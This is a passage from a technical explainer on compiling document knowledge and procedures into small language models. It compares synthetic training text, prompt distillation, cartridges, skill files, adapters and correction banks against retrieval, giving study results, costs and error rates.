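Training on the same text repeatedly doesn't solve this. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, tuning the number of passes. The model then did worse on questions about those texts than it had before training. Yang and colleagues suspect that heavy training on such narrow text damages a model's general command of English. They also point to the *reversal curse*: a model that has learned "A is B" often can't recall A when given B. A model trained on "Alder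 Freight requires thirty days' notice" may be unable to name the supplier that requires thirty days' notice.

Varied restatements work much better. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages and trained the same model on the results. Before training, it correctly answered 31% of 974 questions about the passages. Five generated texts per passage raised this to 58%, 27 raised it to 71%, and 3,200 raised it to 91%, the same score as when the model had the passage in its prompt. The model wrote its own training text, so the gain can't come from a larger model's knowledge.

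### EntiGraph

Yang and colleagues' method, EntiGraph, produces variety by changing what each text is about. The teacher lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document. It then takes them two or three at a time and, with the document in its prompt, writes about how they relate. The small model trains on these texts by ordinary next-token prediction. A contract with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so it could yield over a thousand different texts, many of which would mention the notice period.

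The 265 articles and books contained 1.3 million tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo generated 455 million tokens of new text from them. Training Llama 3 8B on two passes through that text, mixed with some general web text, raised its score on the 4,609 multiple-choice questions from 39.5% to 56.2%. Plain paraphrasing improved the score so much more slowly that the team stopped at 38 million tokens.

EntiGraph still raised the score only about 80% as much as retrieval did. The untrained model scored 60.4% with retrieval, helped by a search that found the right article for 99.6% of the questions. The trained model scored 62.6% with retrieval.

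It may seem odd that text with no new information teaches a model anything. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple mathematical model in which training memorises the relations that the text spells out and nothing else. If the source links A to B and B to C, a model trained on it learns those two links but not the one from A to C. EntiGraph writes out the missing link. Suppose a given link has a chance $a$ of appearing in each new text. After $t$ texts, the chance that the model has learned it is

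$$1-(1-a)^t$$

A link with a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing in any one text has a 63% probability of appearing at least once in 1,000 texts. A link with a 1-in-100,000 chance has only a 1% probability of appearing in those 1,000 texts, and needs 100,000 texts to reach 63%. Real collections contain links with a wide range of probabilities, so each tenfold increase in text can add a similar number of points to the score. The gains end once the teacher has written down everything that follows from the documents. The measured scores fitted this curve closely, though they had not levelled off at 455 million tokens.

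### Active Reading

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) has the model generate its own strategies for studying each document, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one. The model then restates the document using each strategy separately, and the results become the training text. In a second version, the prompt also describes the upcoming test, and the model generates likely questions before it proposes strategies.

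The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each method. One test had 3,449 questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia, and the other covered company filings. The last row shows the untrained model with the right document in its prompt.

| Training text | Wikipedia facts (%) | Facts in filings (%) | All questions on filings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
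| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| None, but document in prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

The version made with knowledge of the test scored 66.3% on the Wikipedia facts, slightly better than having the document in the prompt. On the filings, training scored well below having the document in the prompt, especially on the full set, which includes questions that need calculation or reasoning.

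Active Reading did best even though the generated questions and answers covered more facts. With about 75 texts per document, every method covered most of the answers. The methods differed more clearly in variety, since Active Reading's texts shared much less wording with one another than the other methods' texts did.

A larger teacher didn't help here either. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% after training on text from a model of its own size and 62.3% after training on text from a 70-billion-parameter one. Han and colleagues, however, found that a larger teacher improved scores by 4.5% on average when it generated documents, including Active Reading's, but made almost no difference when it generated question-and-answer pairs. Anybody paying for a large teacher should probably use it for the documents and let a cheap model write the questions, as Han and colleagues did.

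Active Reading also works less well as the collection grows. When Lin and colleagues trained on 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, the model recalled far fewer of the original facts. Raising the learning rate and mixing in much more ordinary pre-training text fixed this. They then generated a trillion tokens from all of Wikipedia and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7% to 24%, above the 17% scored by a 405-billion-parameter Llama model but still far below the 66% it could reach when trained only on the relevant articles.

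### The 2026 recipes

The elaborate first stages may not be necessary. Tang and colleagues replaced them with seven fixed prompts, which ask for things like a case study, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation. On Yang and colleagues' 265 texts, with the same amount of training text, this method scored 57.0%. Active Reading scored 51.8% with the same teacher, and EntiGraph scored 56.2% with a teacher that cost about 50 times as much. In the five documents Tang and colleagues examined, some of the strategies invented for Active Reading made the model perform worse than it did with no training.

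Han and colleagues got their better results by combining equal parts of two kinds of text. Questions with explained answers mainly teach the model how to recall a fact, and rewritten documents mainly supply the facts. This would explain why practice questions about patient records helped a model being trained on the stories. The documents improved further when the teacher wrote each one around a particular question. Each training text also needs to name its source. In early trials, leaving out details such as the company's name lowered accuracy, presumably because the model couldn't match each figure to its company.

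*DKL* (2026) reports good results with much less generated text, from a method that also trains on the original documents.

### What this costs a small model

Smaller models need more text. Han and colleagues estimate that to match retrieval on the stories, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters needs 102 times as much text as the originals contain, one with 4 billion needs 177 times, and one with 1.7 billion needs 813 times. These figures are projected from runs that stopped at about 50 times.

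Suppose the office has a million tokens of contracts and minutes. A 1.7-billion-parameter model would need 813 million tokens of training text. Writing that text with DeepSeek V4 Flash would cost about $230, at $0.28 per million output tokens. A large model on the office laptop, writing 20 tokens a second, would take about 15 months. Training the small model would be extra. Han and colleagues estimate their largest run, including the writing, at 18.5 hours on one H100, but they assume the chip always runs at its advertised peak speed and count only one of the two training passes.

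An ordinary computer may be enough to train a small model on a few dozen documents. Figuerola Hurtado (2026), in *Data Quality over Capacity*, trained adapters for a compressed Gemma 4 model on an Apple machine. A strong model extracted facts from each document and wrote ten questions about each fact, eight for training and two for testing. With 15 documents, the adapter answered 84% of the test questions. The same model without the adapter answered 59% with BM25 retrieval and 66% when given the right passage.

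That comparison makes the adapter look better than it is. The scoring program checked for matching words, which favors a model trained to answer in the expected style, and every test question was about a fact that the training questions also covered. If the teacher missed a fact, it would be absent from both the adapter and the test, but retrieval could still find it.

The wording of the answers mattered more than any change to the training method. Shortening the answers to one to six words and dropping trivia raised overall accuracy from 58% to 86%, although short answers are also easier to reproduce. The adapter's size mattered as the collection grew. An adapter that recalled 71% of the facts from 25 documents recalled 50% from 50 documents, and one twice the size recalled 64%. For 99 documents, the best result was 68%, with a 1.65 GB adapter. That is about 17 MB per document, whereas a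 20-page contract takes up about 60 KB as plain text. Figuerola Hurtado ran each setting only once.

### Prompt distillation

*Prompt distillation*, also called context distillation, uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy has the document in its prompt and the student copy doesn't. Both process the same questions and answers about the document, and training adjusts the student until its next-token probabilities match the teacher's.

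Suppose the question is how much notice Alder Freight requires. With the contract in its prompt, the teacher might give "30" a probability of 0.97, while the student, without the contract, might give it 0.05. Forward KL then pushes the student's probability up with a strength of 0.92. If the teacher didn't have the contract either, it would also give "30" a probability of 0.05, and the push would be zero. The weak supervision that He and colleagues found on rare facts should therefore be much less of a problem here, because the answer is in the teacher's prompt.

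*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt distillation with ordinary next-token training on the same generated conversations. Prompt distillation scored 3.7 percentage points higher on questions about patient records. On translation from Kalamang, a language with few written sources, it scored 33.5 out of 100 for overlap with the correct translation, compared with 24.9 for next-token training.

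### Compact trained memories

The same training can produce a small file instead of a changed model. The key-value cache that a model builds while reading a document has one position per token, so a long document needs a large cache. Eyuboglu and colleagues' *cartridge* is a much shorter cache trained to replace it. A 12,000-token document might need only 600 positions.

Training starts from the cache of the document's opening tokens and changes only the cartridge, not the model's weights. The model writes questions and answers about short stretches of the document, and prompt distillation adjusts the cartridge until the model answers as if it had the text in its prompt. When the cartridge was trained only to predict the document's text, the model could recite the document almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of question.

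To answer a user, the computer loads the finished file and processes only the question. In tests, answers using cartridges matched the quality of answers using the full document, with 38.6 times less memory on average, and a server with many users could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. A cartridge can also cover a text too long for the context window. Eyuboglu and colleagues compressed a 484,000-token Kalamang textbook for a model with a 128,000-token window. Making one good cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model took about half an hour on eight H100s, so it is worthwhile only for documents that people ask about often.

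An office would want one cartridge per document, so that it could replace each one separately. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that two separately trained cartridges worked together, but Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) found in *Cartridges at Scale* that larger numbers did not. They made cartridges for 20 patient records and tested the model on five-way multiple-choice questions. It answered 74% correctly with only the right cartridge loaded, but 26% with all 20 loaded, which was below the 38% it scored with no record at all. When the cartridges were trained together, often with several loaded at once, the model scored 79% with only the right cartridge and 78% with all 20. With the full record in the prompt instead, it scored 87%.

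Hardalov and colleagues then used ordinary retrieval to decide which cartridges to load. This matched the best score from retrieved text, 75.4%, while using 2,673 positions instead of 9,860 tokens. How far a document can be compressed without losing accuracy depends on its content. Accuracy on IBM support notes did not fall when they were compressed to a hundredth of their length. On questions about financial tables, accuracy fell from 67% with the full report to 63% at half its length and 45% at a twentieth.

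Cartridges take up few positions in the model's context but need a lot of storage. For Qwen3-8B, a 10,000-token contract shrunk to 500 positions takes up about 74 MB. Five hundred such contracts would fill about 37 GB as Cartridges, compared with roughly 20 MB as text.

In *Latent Context Compilation*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) train a temporary adapter to compress a document into a short row of *buffer tokens*, without writing questions about it. They train the adapter so that the model can repeat the document from the buffer tokens alone and respond to unrelated instructions as it would with the full document in its prompt. After training, they discard the adapter and keep only the buffer tokens' cache. With Llama 3.1 8B and documents compressed to a sixteenth of their size, they report that this preserved more detail than methods that prune text, compress the cache or train a document into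 an adapter. They tested five long texts from each collection and did not compare the method with Cartridges.

Both kinds of memory work only with the model they were made for, because they consist of that model's internal numbers. An office that replaces its small model would have to remake every file, whereas a store of written entries works with any model.

### False answers and lost skills

Training on new facts can make a model more likely to invent others. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues reported in 2024 that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and may give more false answers afterwards. Lin and colleagues and Figuerola Hurtado both cite this result. One likely reason for the false answers is that each unfamiliar example rewards the model for stating something it had no basis for. A partly learned fact can also produce a plausible error. One of Lin and colleagues' partly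 trained models named Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 winner of an award he had won in a different year.

Later work suggests that the risk depends on how the training presents the facts. Yang and colleagues asked their models to summarise articles without seeing them. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the raw texts made more false claims but added almost no important true ones. The EntiGraph model added true claims with only a small rise in false ones, roughly as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did.

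A trained model can also learn to decline questions about facts it has never seen. Figuerola Hurtado's test included such questions and counted declining as the correct response. With the adapter, the model scored 85.7% overall and 84.2% on known facts, so it must have declined more than 85% of the questions about unseen facts. Without the adapter, it scored about 0% overall, so it must have almost never declined.

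Damage to other skills is better documented. Thinking Machines' model, for example, lost 40 points on instruction following when it was trained on company documents alone. When chat data made up 30% of the training text, it scored 79%, compared with 85% for the original model. On-policy distillation on ordinary chat prompts, with the original model as teacher, then raised the score to 83%. The score on the document questions also rose, from 36% to 41%. The method works because the original model is already good at the behaviour that the student has lost.

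A cheaper repair averages the two sets of weights. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inject, Align, Recover*, first train a model to reconstruct the documents, then train it on questions and answers, and finally merge it with the original. In the simplest merge, with $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta_1$ for the trained ones, the result is

$$\theta=\theta_0+\lambda(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

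At $\lambda=0.7$, the merged model keeps 70% of every change. The team tried 12 merges for each model and used questions set aside for that purpose to choose one. Across eight combinations of model and document collection, the full procedure beat plain question-and-answer training by an average of 3.6 points on the documents and 12.1 points on general tests. Merging needs no further training, so it is worth trying before methods that need more compute. The document scores remained modest, though. Qwen3-4B reached 50.5% on one collection, including partly correct answers.

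Other methods limit the damage from the start. In *MixSD* (2026), the original model helps write the training text with the correct answer in its prompt, so the new fact is in wording to which the model already assigns high probability. Cartridges leave the weights unchanged. As Eyuboglu and colleagues made their cartridges larger, the model's score on the general exam MMLU fell only from 54.7% to 54.3%. With adapters, it fell to 45.3%.

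### Choosing between a store and weights

The studies above compare training with retrieval of raw passages. None tested training against retrieval of compiled entries, which would probably perform better because a small model reads them much more reliably than raw passages.

A store is safer for thousands of separate facts. Each new entry makes lookup slightly harder but leaves the other entries intact. Training new material into the weights can make the model forget old material, as happened with the larger Wikipedia collection until Lin and colleagues changed the training mixture.

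If Alder Freight's notice period goes up from 30 to 60 days, somebody can edit the store's entry in a minute. A trained model may have been trained on hundreds of texts containing the old figure, and the teacher would have to write hundreds more with the new one. Updating a cartridge takes more work than editing the store but less than retraining the model, since the office could retrain the file for that one contract.

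People who need to check an answer can get the sentence it came from only from the store. A trained model can learn to name its sources, but it produces the name in the same way as the fact and can get both wrong. With cartridges, it is at least possible to tell which documents the system loaded, but Hardalov and colleagues warn that private information remaining in a cartridge is hard to identify or remove.

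Training facts into the weights is most worthwhile when an answer draws on many parts of a text, because a lookup returns only a few passages, while training can spread connections across the whole model. On questions that required evidence from several of 609 news articles, Tang and colleagues' training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 61% to 87% without any lookup. But the benefit depends on the kind of connection. When questions about filings needed calculation, Active Reading did much worse than putting the document in the prompt. Ordinary code can list every supplier with a notice period of more than 30 days by filtering the store's notice-period field, and it won't miss any, so the office doesn't need to train a model to remember them.

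## Compiling procedures into adapters, skill files and banks of corrections

A procedure is knowledge of how to do something, such as telling a signed amendment from a draft or calculating the last day to give notice on a contract. A teacher can compile a procedure into a program, a skill file, an adapter or a bank of corrections, so that the small model doesn't have to work out the method itself.

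Procedures are often easier to check than facts because a computer can run them on cases with known answers. A program that gives the right notice date for 50 past contracts will probably get the next one right too, because it applies the same steps. By contrast, somebody has to read Alder Freight's contract to check an entry saying the company requires 30 days' notice, and finding that entry correct is little evidence that the next supplier's entry is correct.

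The test needs enough cases, though. A procedure that fails on a share $p$ of cases will pass all $n$ randomly chosen cases with probability $(1-p)^n$. If it fails on 10% of cases, it will pass a three-case test 73% of the time. Bringing that below 5% takes 29 cases, or about 300 for a procedure that fails 1% of the time. The known answers also have to come from a source other than the teacher, or the test will only show that the procedure agrees with the teacher.

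### Programs

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 three solved examples of a task and asked for a Python function that would solve similar problems. GPT-4 then tested the function on three more solved examples. The system saved the function with those tests, which show how to turn a question into a function call. After that, the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo only had to pick out the inputs from each new question and call the function. To schedule a meeting, for example, it supplied everyone's free times and the function found the overlap.

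The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 240 questions per task. Without the function, the models reasoned in words on the first four tasks and answered directly on the last two.

| Task | GPT-3.5 without the function | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's function | GPT-4 without the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting five objects in order | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
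| Closing open brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

Written reasoning was much less reusable. When GPT-3.5 received GPT-4's worked solutions instead of a function, it scored 37% on the ordering task.

Writing the function takes a capable model. GPT-4 produced a valid scheduling function in three of five attempts. GPT-3.5 failed all five, as well as every attempt at the ordering and swapping tasks, mainly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen. Calling the function also takes some ability. With GPT-4's scheduling function, the original GPT-3 models scored from 0% for the smallest to 63% for the largest.

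A teacher can also write programs from records of tasks that an agent has completed. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for steps shared by many successful runs. In one run, the agent might search two drawers, a desk and a bed for a book. In another, it might search two shelves and two drawers for a mug. Both runs follow the same loop: go to the next place, open it if possible, and take the object if it is there. The system writes this loop as a Python function and tests it on tasks it held back. If the function fails, the teacher rewrites it, and the system discards it if it still fails after a set number of attempts. The method assumes that an action always has the same result in the same situation, which is true of filling in a form but not of answering a complaint.

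### Skill files

A skill file usually comes as a folder containing a page of instructions and any scripts, templates or examples they mention. The model reads the instructions when a task needs them.

Carefully selected skill files help on average. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, and the files raised the share of tasks completed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with gains of 4.1 to 25.7 points for individual combinations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that in an earlier round of the same benchmark, files the models had written for themselves lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points on average. Even the selected files made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks. The largest drop, 39 points, came where the model already did well and the file gave conflicting advice.

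A skill file that helps a large model can hurt a small one. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave smaller models public skill files that had worked for a large model. In six of eight tests, the smaller model did worse with the file than without it. Lan and colleagues think such files leave out steps that a large model takes without being told, such as reopening a spreadsheet to check that the edit worked.

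They then had the large model adapt the files. It compared its own record of each training task with the smaller model's, looked for steps the smaller model had skipped or done badly, and wrote those steps into the file. It did this for up to six rounds, and the system kept the version that scored best on 30 validation tasks. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed.

| Model and task | No skill file | Original file | Adapted file |
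|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, spreadsheets | 59.0 | 67.5 | 76.5 or 81.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, spreadsheets | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, spreadsheets | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, spreadsheets | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, data analysis | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 |

GPT-4.1-mini gained a lot, and even the large GPT-5.4 did better with files adapted for the smaller models. For the two Qwen models, the only ones here that would fit on the office laptop, the adapted file did little more than undo the damage. The 4-billion-parameter model completed eight more tasks out of 200 than it did with no file, and the 2-billion-parameter model four more out of 150, which could easily be chance. Lan and colleagues warn that spelling out steps can't make up for an ability the model lacks.

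The largest available model doesn't always write the best skill files either. *SkillGen* (2026) reports 120 tests in which one model used a skill file made by another. The file did no harm in 70% of them and raised the score by more than five points in 42%. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the files that helped other models most came from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. *WikiSkill* (2026) reports that files from a 4-billion-parameter model raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on a mathematics test from 33.0% to 67.5%. Files of general methods transferred well, but files containing workarounds for one model's quirks could make another model worse. An office should test its own small model with and without each file, regardless of which model wrote the file.

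Choosing the right file is also difficult. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), even large models lost much of the benefit when they had to find the useful files among 34,000 others. An office with a dozen procedures can avoid this by having ordinary code pick the file for each kind of task.

Long skill files also take time to read, and *SkillSmith* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents on seven SkillsBench tasks never used about half of what they loaded. In the SkillSmith system, a large model reads each skill folder once and lists its operations, the inputs each one needs and the conditions for running it. At run time, the agent picks an operation from a short summary, and the system runs the matching script or returns only the relevant instructions. The original folder remains available in case the list is missing something.

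GPT-5.5 completed all seven tasks with either the compiled skills or the original folders. It used 620,000 tokens and 494 seconds with the compiled skills, compared with 1.5 million tokens and 999 seconds with the original folders. With no skills, it completed six tasks and used 699,000 tokens and 924 seconds. Most of the tokens saved by compiling were therefore ones that the original folders had added, but the compiled skills also nearly halved the time compared with using no skills. Compiling took about 3,100 tokens per skill, fewer than it saved on the first use.

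Skills compiled by Claude Opus 4.7 also let DeepSeek V4 Flash complete three tasks that it had failed with the original folders, including filling in a job offer from a Word template. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 still failed five of the seven tasks. Xu and colleagues note that a compiled skill inherits any outdated content or gaps in the original, and that it needs checking again whenever the tools or file formats it relies on change.

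### Adapters for a single task

Some tasks are easy to describe but hard to program. An office might want to label incoming documents as contracts, amendments, drafts or revocations, but no simple rule will recognise every revocation letter. In *Compile by Training*, Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026) turn a written description of such a task into an adapter for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

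The teachers, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, read the description and write about 2,400 pairs of example inputs and correct outputs. Another model predicts a rough adapter from the description in a few seconds, and the system then trains that adapter on the examples for 100 steps. In the run phase, the small model loads the adapter and a short prompt and processes each new document locally. The hosted service and the teachers receive the description but not the documents.

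Deng and colleagues tested this on descriptions for which the rough adapter's output had never exactly matched the reference answer. GPT-5.5 judged whether each output was correct, given the description, the input and the reference answer, ignoring formatting differences. It judged the rough adapter correct 22.4% of the time and the trained one 83.6%. The rough adapter took 3.5 seconds to build and the trained one 50.9. The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels on 97.7% of 128 outputs, so the scores are probably close to what a person would give. The size of the gain is less representative of tasks in general, because the test includes only tasks on which the rough adapter did badly.

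The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. In a separate test on development tasks, the trained adapter scored 74.6% when GPT-5.4-mini wrote all 3,600 examples and 85.1% when GPT-5.5 wrote a third of them. Increasing the number of examples from 1,440 to 7,200 raised the score only from 82.1% to 86.6%. But GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so some of the gain from adding it as a teacher may come from the adapter learning to interpret ambiguous descriptions as the judge does.

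The system checks the format of the teachers' examples, but not whether the answers are correct. Deng and colleagues warn that an adapter may inherit its teachers' errors, and nobody can find those errors by reading the adapter. People can still test it on cases they have labelled themselves. The researchers did this for an adapter that turns commands such as "jump twice, then dance" into instructions for an animated figure, and it got 43 of 44 right. The office could test the adapter for document labels in the same way, on a few hundred documents that its staff have already sorted. An error rate of one in six, as on the hard tasks, would be far too high for labels that decide which notice period is in force.

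### Conversations with many steps

In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained small models to follow procedures from start to finish. Handling an insurance claim, for example, takes many decisions, each of which depends on what the customer has already said. They drew each procedure as a flowchart and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write thousands of conversations that followed different paths through it. They then trained all of the small model's weights on those conversations. In the run phase, the model receives a one-line prompt and no flowchart.

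The comparison system was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the whole flowchart in its prompt. Each system handled 200 simulated customers per task, and Claude scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on task success, accuracy with the customer's details, consistency, handling of surprises and naturalness.

| Procedure | Steps in the flowchart | Small model | Scores relative to Claude's | Cost relative to Claude's |
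|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 3 billion parameters | 82–102% | 1/128 |
| Support for Zoom, a video-call program | 14 | 8 billion | 87–97% | 1/296 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 8 billion | 92–98% | 1/462 |

Claude also wrote the training conversations and played the customers, so its scores might favour models that sound like it. This is less of a concern because GPT-4.1 scored the same conversations and put the small models at 83–99% of Claude's level.

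The scores don't show that the models' statements were true. In one sample conversation with top marks for task success and naturalness, the travel model recommended Kyoto's Gion Festival "in late May/early June", but the festival takes place in July. The accuracy score could easily miss this because it mainly measures whether the model used the customer's own details correctly. The mistake fits the earlier evidence that students learn skills more readily than facts. Conversations are also harder to check by running them because there is no single right answer, though ordinary code can at least confirm that the model asked for a policy number before discussing a settlement.

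The cost figures assume that a rented A100 GPU, at $2.50 an hour, is always busy with many conversations at once. Rented around the clock, it costs $60 a day, about as much as having Claude handle 580 Zoom conversations. Setting up a procedure costs another $50–80. Dennis and colleagues say the savings cover this within 500 conversations, but at about 10 cents saved per Zoom conversation, recovering $80 would take nearly 800. When the procedure changes, rebuilding the model takes 30–50 minutes on eight H200 GPUs or three to four hours on one A100.

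An office could get most of the benefit without any training. In the travel test, the researchers also used ordinary code to track the flowchart and give the untrained 3-billion-parameter model instructions at each turn. This version scored 3.93 for task success, compared with 4.11 for the trained model, and failed with 9 of the 200 customers, compared with 11. The trained model did slightly better on the other scores, but changing the procedure in the code version only requires editing the flowchart.

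In Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, models with adapters did much worse on these conversations than fully trained models. For task success, they scored between 2.10 and 2.54 on travel and between 1.90 and 2.10 on insurance claims, where full training scored 4.47. The gap was smaller on Zoom support, where they scored 3.99 to 4.14 and full training scored 4.50. On travel, at least 95% of the adapter models' conversations reached an ending, but often after skipping a decision or failing to collect necessary information. GPT-4.1 gave the travel adapters higher scores, 3.10 to 3.69, but still ranked them below full training.

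Dennis and colleagues blame the adapter's limited form. Full training can change every number in a table of weights $W$ independently. The usual kind of adapter, called LoRA, can add only a product of two much thinner tables:

$$W'=W+BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is the adapter's *rank*. For a table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, an adapter of rank 32 has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 4.2 million. The researchers calculated that even the best rank-128 approximation of the changes made by full training would capture only 43–51% of them, measured by the sum of their squares.

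This shows that an adapter can't copy what full training did, but a different and simpler change might work just as well. If rank were the main problem, larger adapters should have done better, but on travel the largest did worst. The researchers tried only one learning rate for adapters, so the cause remains uncertain. For now, an adapter is a reasonable choice for a task with one input and one output, but risky for a long conversation with many branches.

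### Banks of corrections

A bank of corrections helps a small model at the points where its reasoning tends to go wrong. For each token it reads or writes, a model holds a long list of numbers called its *internal state*, and a hint in the prompt changes those numbers. Reusable Latent Correction, the method in *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning*, saves this change as a correction that the small model can use later without the hint.

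To build the bank, the system has the small model attempt nearly 15,000 mathematics problems with known answers and collects the ones the model gets wrong. It then looks for steps where the model seems unsure, meaning that its middle layers' predictions differ from its final one. For each such step, the teacher, Qwen3-Max, writes a diagnosis, the next thing to do and a trap to avoid. The small model then redoes the step with this hint.

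Let $c$ be the problem and the solution so far, $g$ the hint, $s^-$ the original step and $s^+$ the new one. With $h$ for the internal state at the last token and $\bar h$ for its average over a step, the system saves two differences:

$$v_1=h(c,g)-h(c)\qquad v_2=\bar h(s^+)-\bar h(s^-)$$

The method stores each correction under the model's internal state just before the step it corrects. It keeps corrections only if the finished solution reaches the known answer, which removes those that sounded sensible but didn't work. However, it keeps every correction from a successful solution, even if only one helped.

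In the run phase, the system compares the model's current state with the stored ones before each step. If it finds a close match, it averages the corrections from up to three of the nearest stored states and adds them to the model's state. By default, it adds half of $v_1$ before the step and a quarter of $v_2$ at each token of the step. In one example, the small model calculated a profit of zero because it left out the seller's 50% price increase. With corrections from the bank, it included the increase and got the right answer, $90.

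Across five tests of mathematics and science, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 47.45% to 55.42%, slightly above the 54.51% of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. That average gives a test of 30 problems the same weight as one of 1,319. More than half of the gain comes from ten extra correct answers on the two smallest tests, which together have 75 problems. If every problem counts equally, the score rises from about 79% to 84%.

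The gain also depends on a *router*, a separate 0.5-billion-parameter model that decides whether to use the bank for each problem. When the system always used the bank, the average was only 50.97%, and the scores on the three largest tests were slightly lower than with no bank. On those tests, the corrections spoiled about as many answers as they fixed, so the improvement came from using the bank selectively.

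Building banks for three sizes of small model cost $52.80 in teacher fees. Live feedback from the teacher cost $7.10 for one run of all three models through the five tests, so the banks become cheaper after about 7.4 such runs, or roughly 15,600 problems per model. These amounts exclude the cost of running the small models. The 7-billion-parameter model scored about as well with the bank as with live feedback, and using the banks added 3–4% to the average time per problem.

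The method needs access to the small model's internal state, so it won't work with a model available only through a hosted service. The corrections are just numbers, so a person can tell what one is for only if the builder keeps the teacher's hint alongside it. The largest obstacle for an office is finding enough problems with known answers. A firm that has ended 40 supplier contracts has only 40 such cases, compared with thousands in school mathematics, and would do better to have the teacher write a program and use those cases to test it.

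## How false entries get into a store, and the checks that catch them

In Wild and colleagues' rewriting test, a cheap teacher wrote facts from press conferences, and the source fully supported 97.6% of them. At that rate, a store of 10,000 entries would contain about 240 that its documents don't fully support. Some may be true, but a reader can't tell which, because all the entries carry the same kind of source and revision number.

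### Kinds of error

A teacher can add to what a source says, change it or leave part of it out, and the source itself can be wrong. These examples extend the made-up Alder Freight file.

| Error | What the source contains | What the store contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Nothing about late fees | Alder Freight charges a 5% late fee |
| Altered number | "thirty days' written notice" | 13 days' notice |
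| Lost qualification | Early deliveries are free on orders over $500 | Early deliveries are free |
| Wrong attribution | The office's own finance manager proposes a price cap | Alder Freight agreed to a price cap |
| Omission | A letter withdrawing the 60-day amendment | Only the amendment's 60 days |
| Faithful copy of a false source | Minutes that give the wrong end date for the contract | The same wrong end date |

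Omission is easy to overlook because the teacher adds no false sentence. The store just keeps an answer that a later document changed. The copied end date is even harder to catch because the entry follows from the minutes, so comparing the two will never reveal the mistake.

### What storage changes

A model that answers live also makes mistakes, but not always the same ones. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions a model gets right on every attempt. The best score was 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*), so even that model got about one easy question in 13 wrong at least once. Longer answers vary more. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, asked GPT-4o-mini 100 times for facts about Vannevar Bush, an American engineer. In the largest group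 of similar runs, a given fact appeared in only 14 of the 52 on average, partly because of differences in wording.

Suppose 500 people ask about Alder Freight's notice period. A model that works out the answer each time, with a 2.4% chance of error, gives about 12 of them a wrong answer. If the answer is worked out once and stored, with the same chance of error, there is a 97.6% chance that all 500 get the right answer and a 2.4% chance that they all get a wrong one. The average number of wrong answers is the same, but when the model works out each answer separately, people who compare answers or ask again will probably notice a disagreement. With a wrong entry in the store, everyone gets the same wrong answer with a citation attached. The difference is smaller in practice because a model that misreads an ambiguous clause once will often misread it again.

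Wild and colleagues acknowledge this problem, saying that "reliable" in their paper's title refers to applying the rules about revisions, not to whether every fact matches its source. One advantage of storage is that a mistake stays in one place, where a checker can find it.

The risk of error also grows with the number of entries an answer draws on. If each entry has a 97.6% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the chance that all $k$ entries behind an answer are supported is $0.976^k$. That is 93% for three entries and 78% for ten. Entries from the same passage are not independent, because a teacher that misreads who "he" refers to may get several facts wrong at once. Errors would then be concentrated in fewer answers, which would tend to contain more than one each.

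### From extraction into answers

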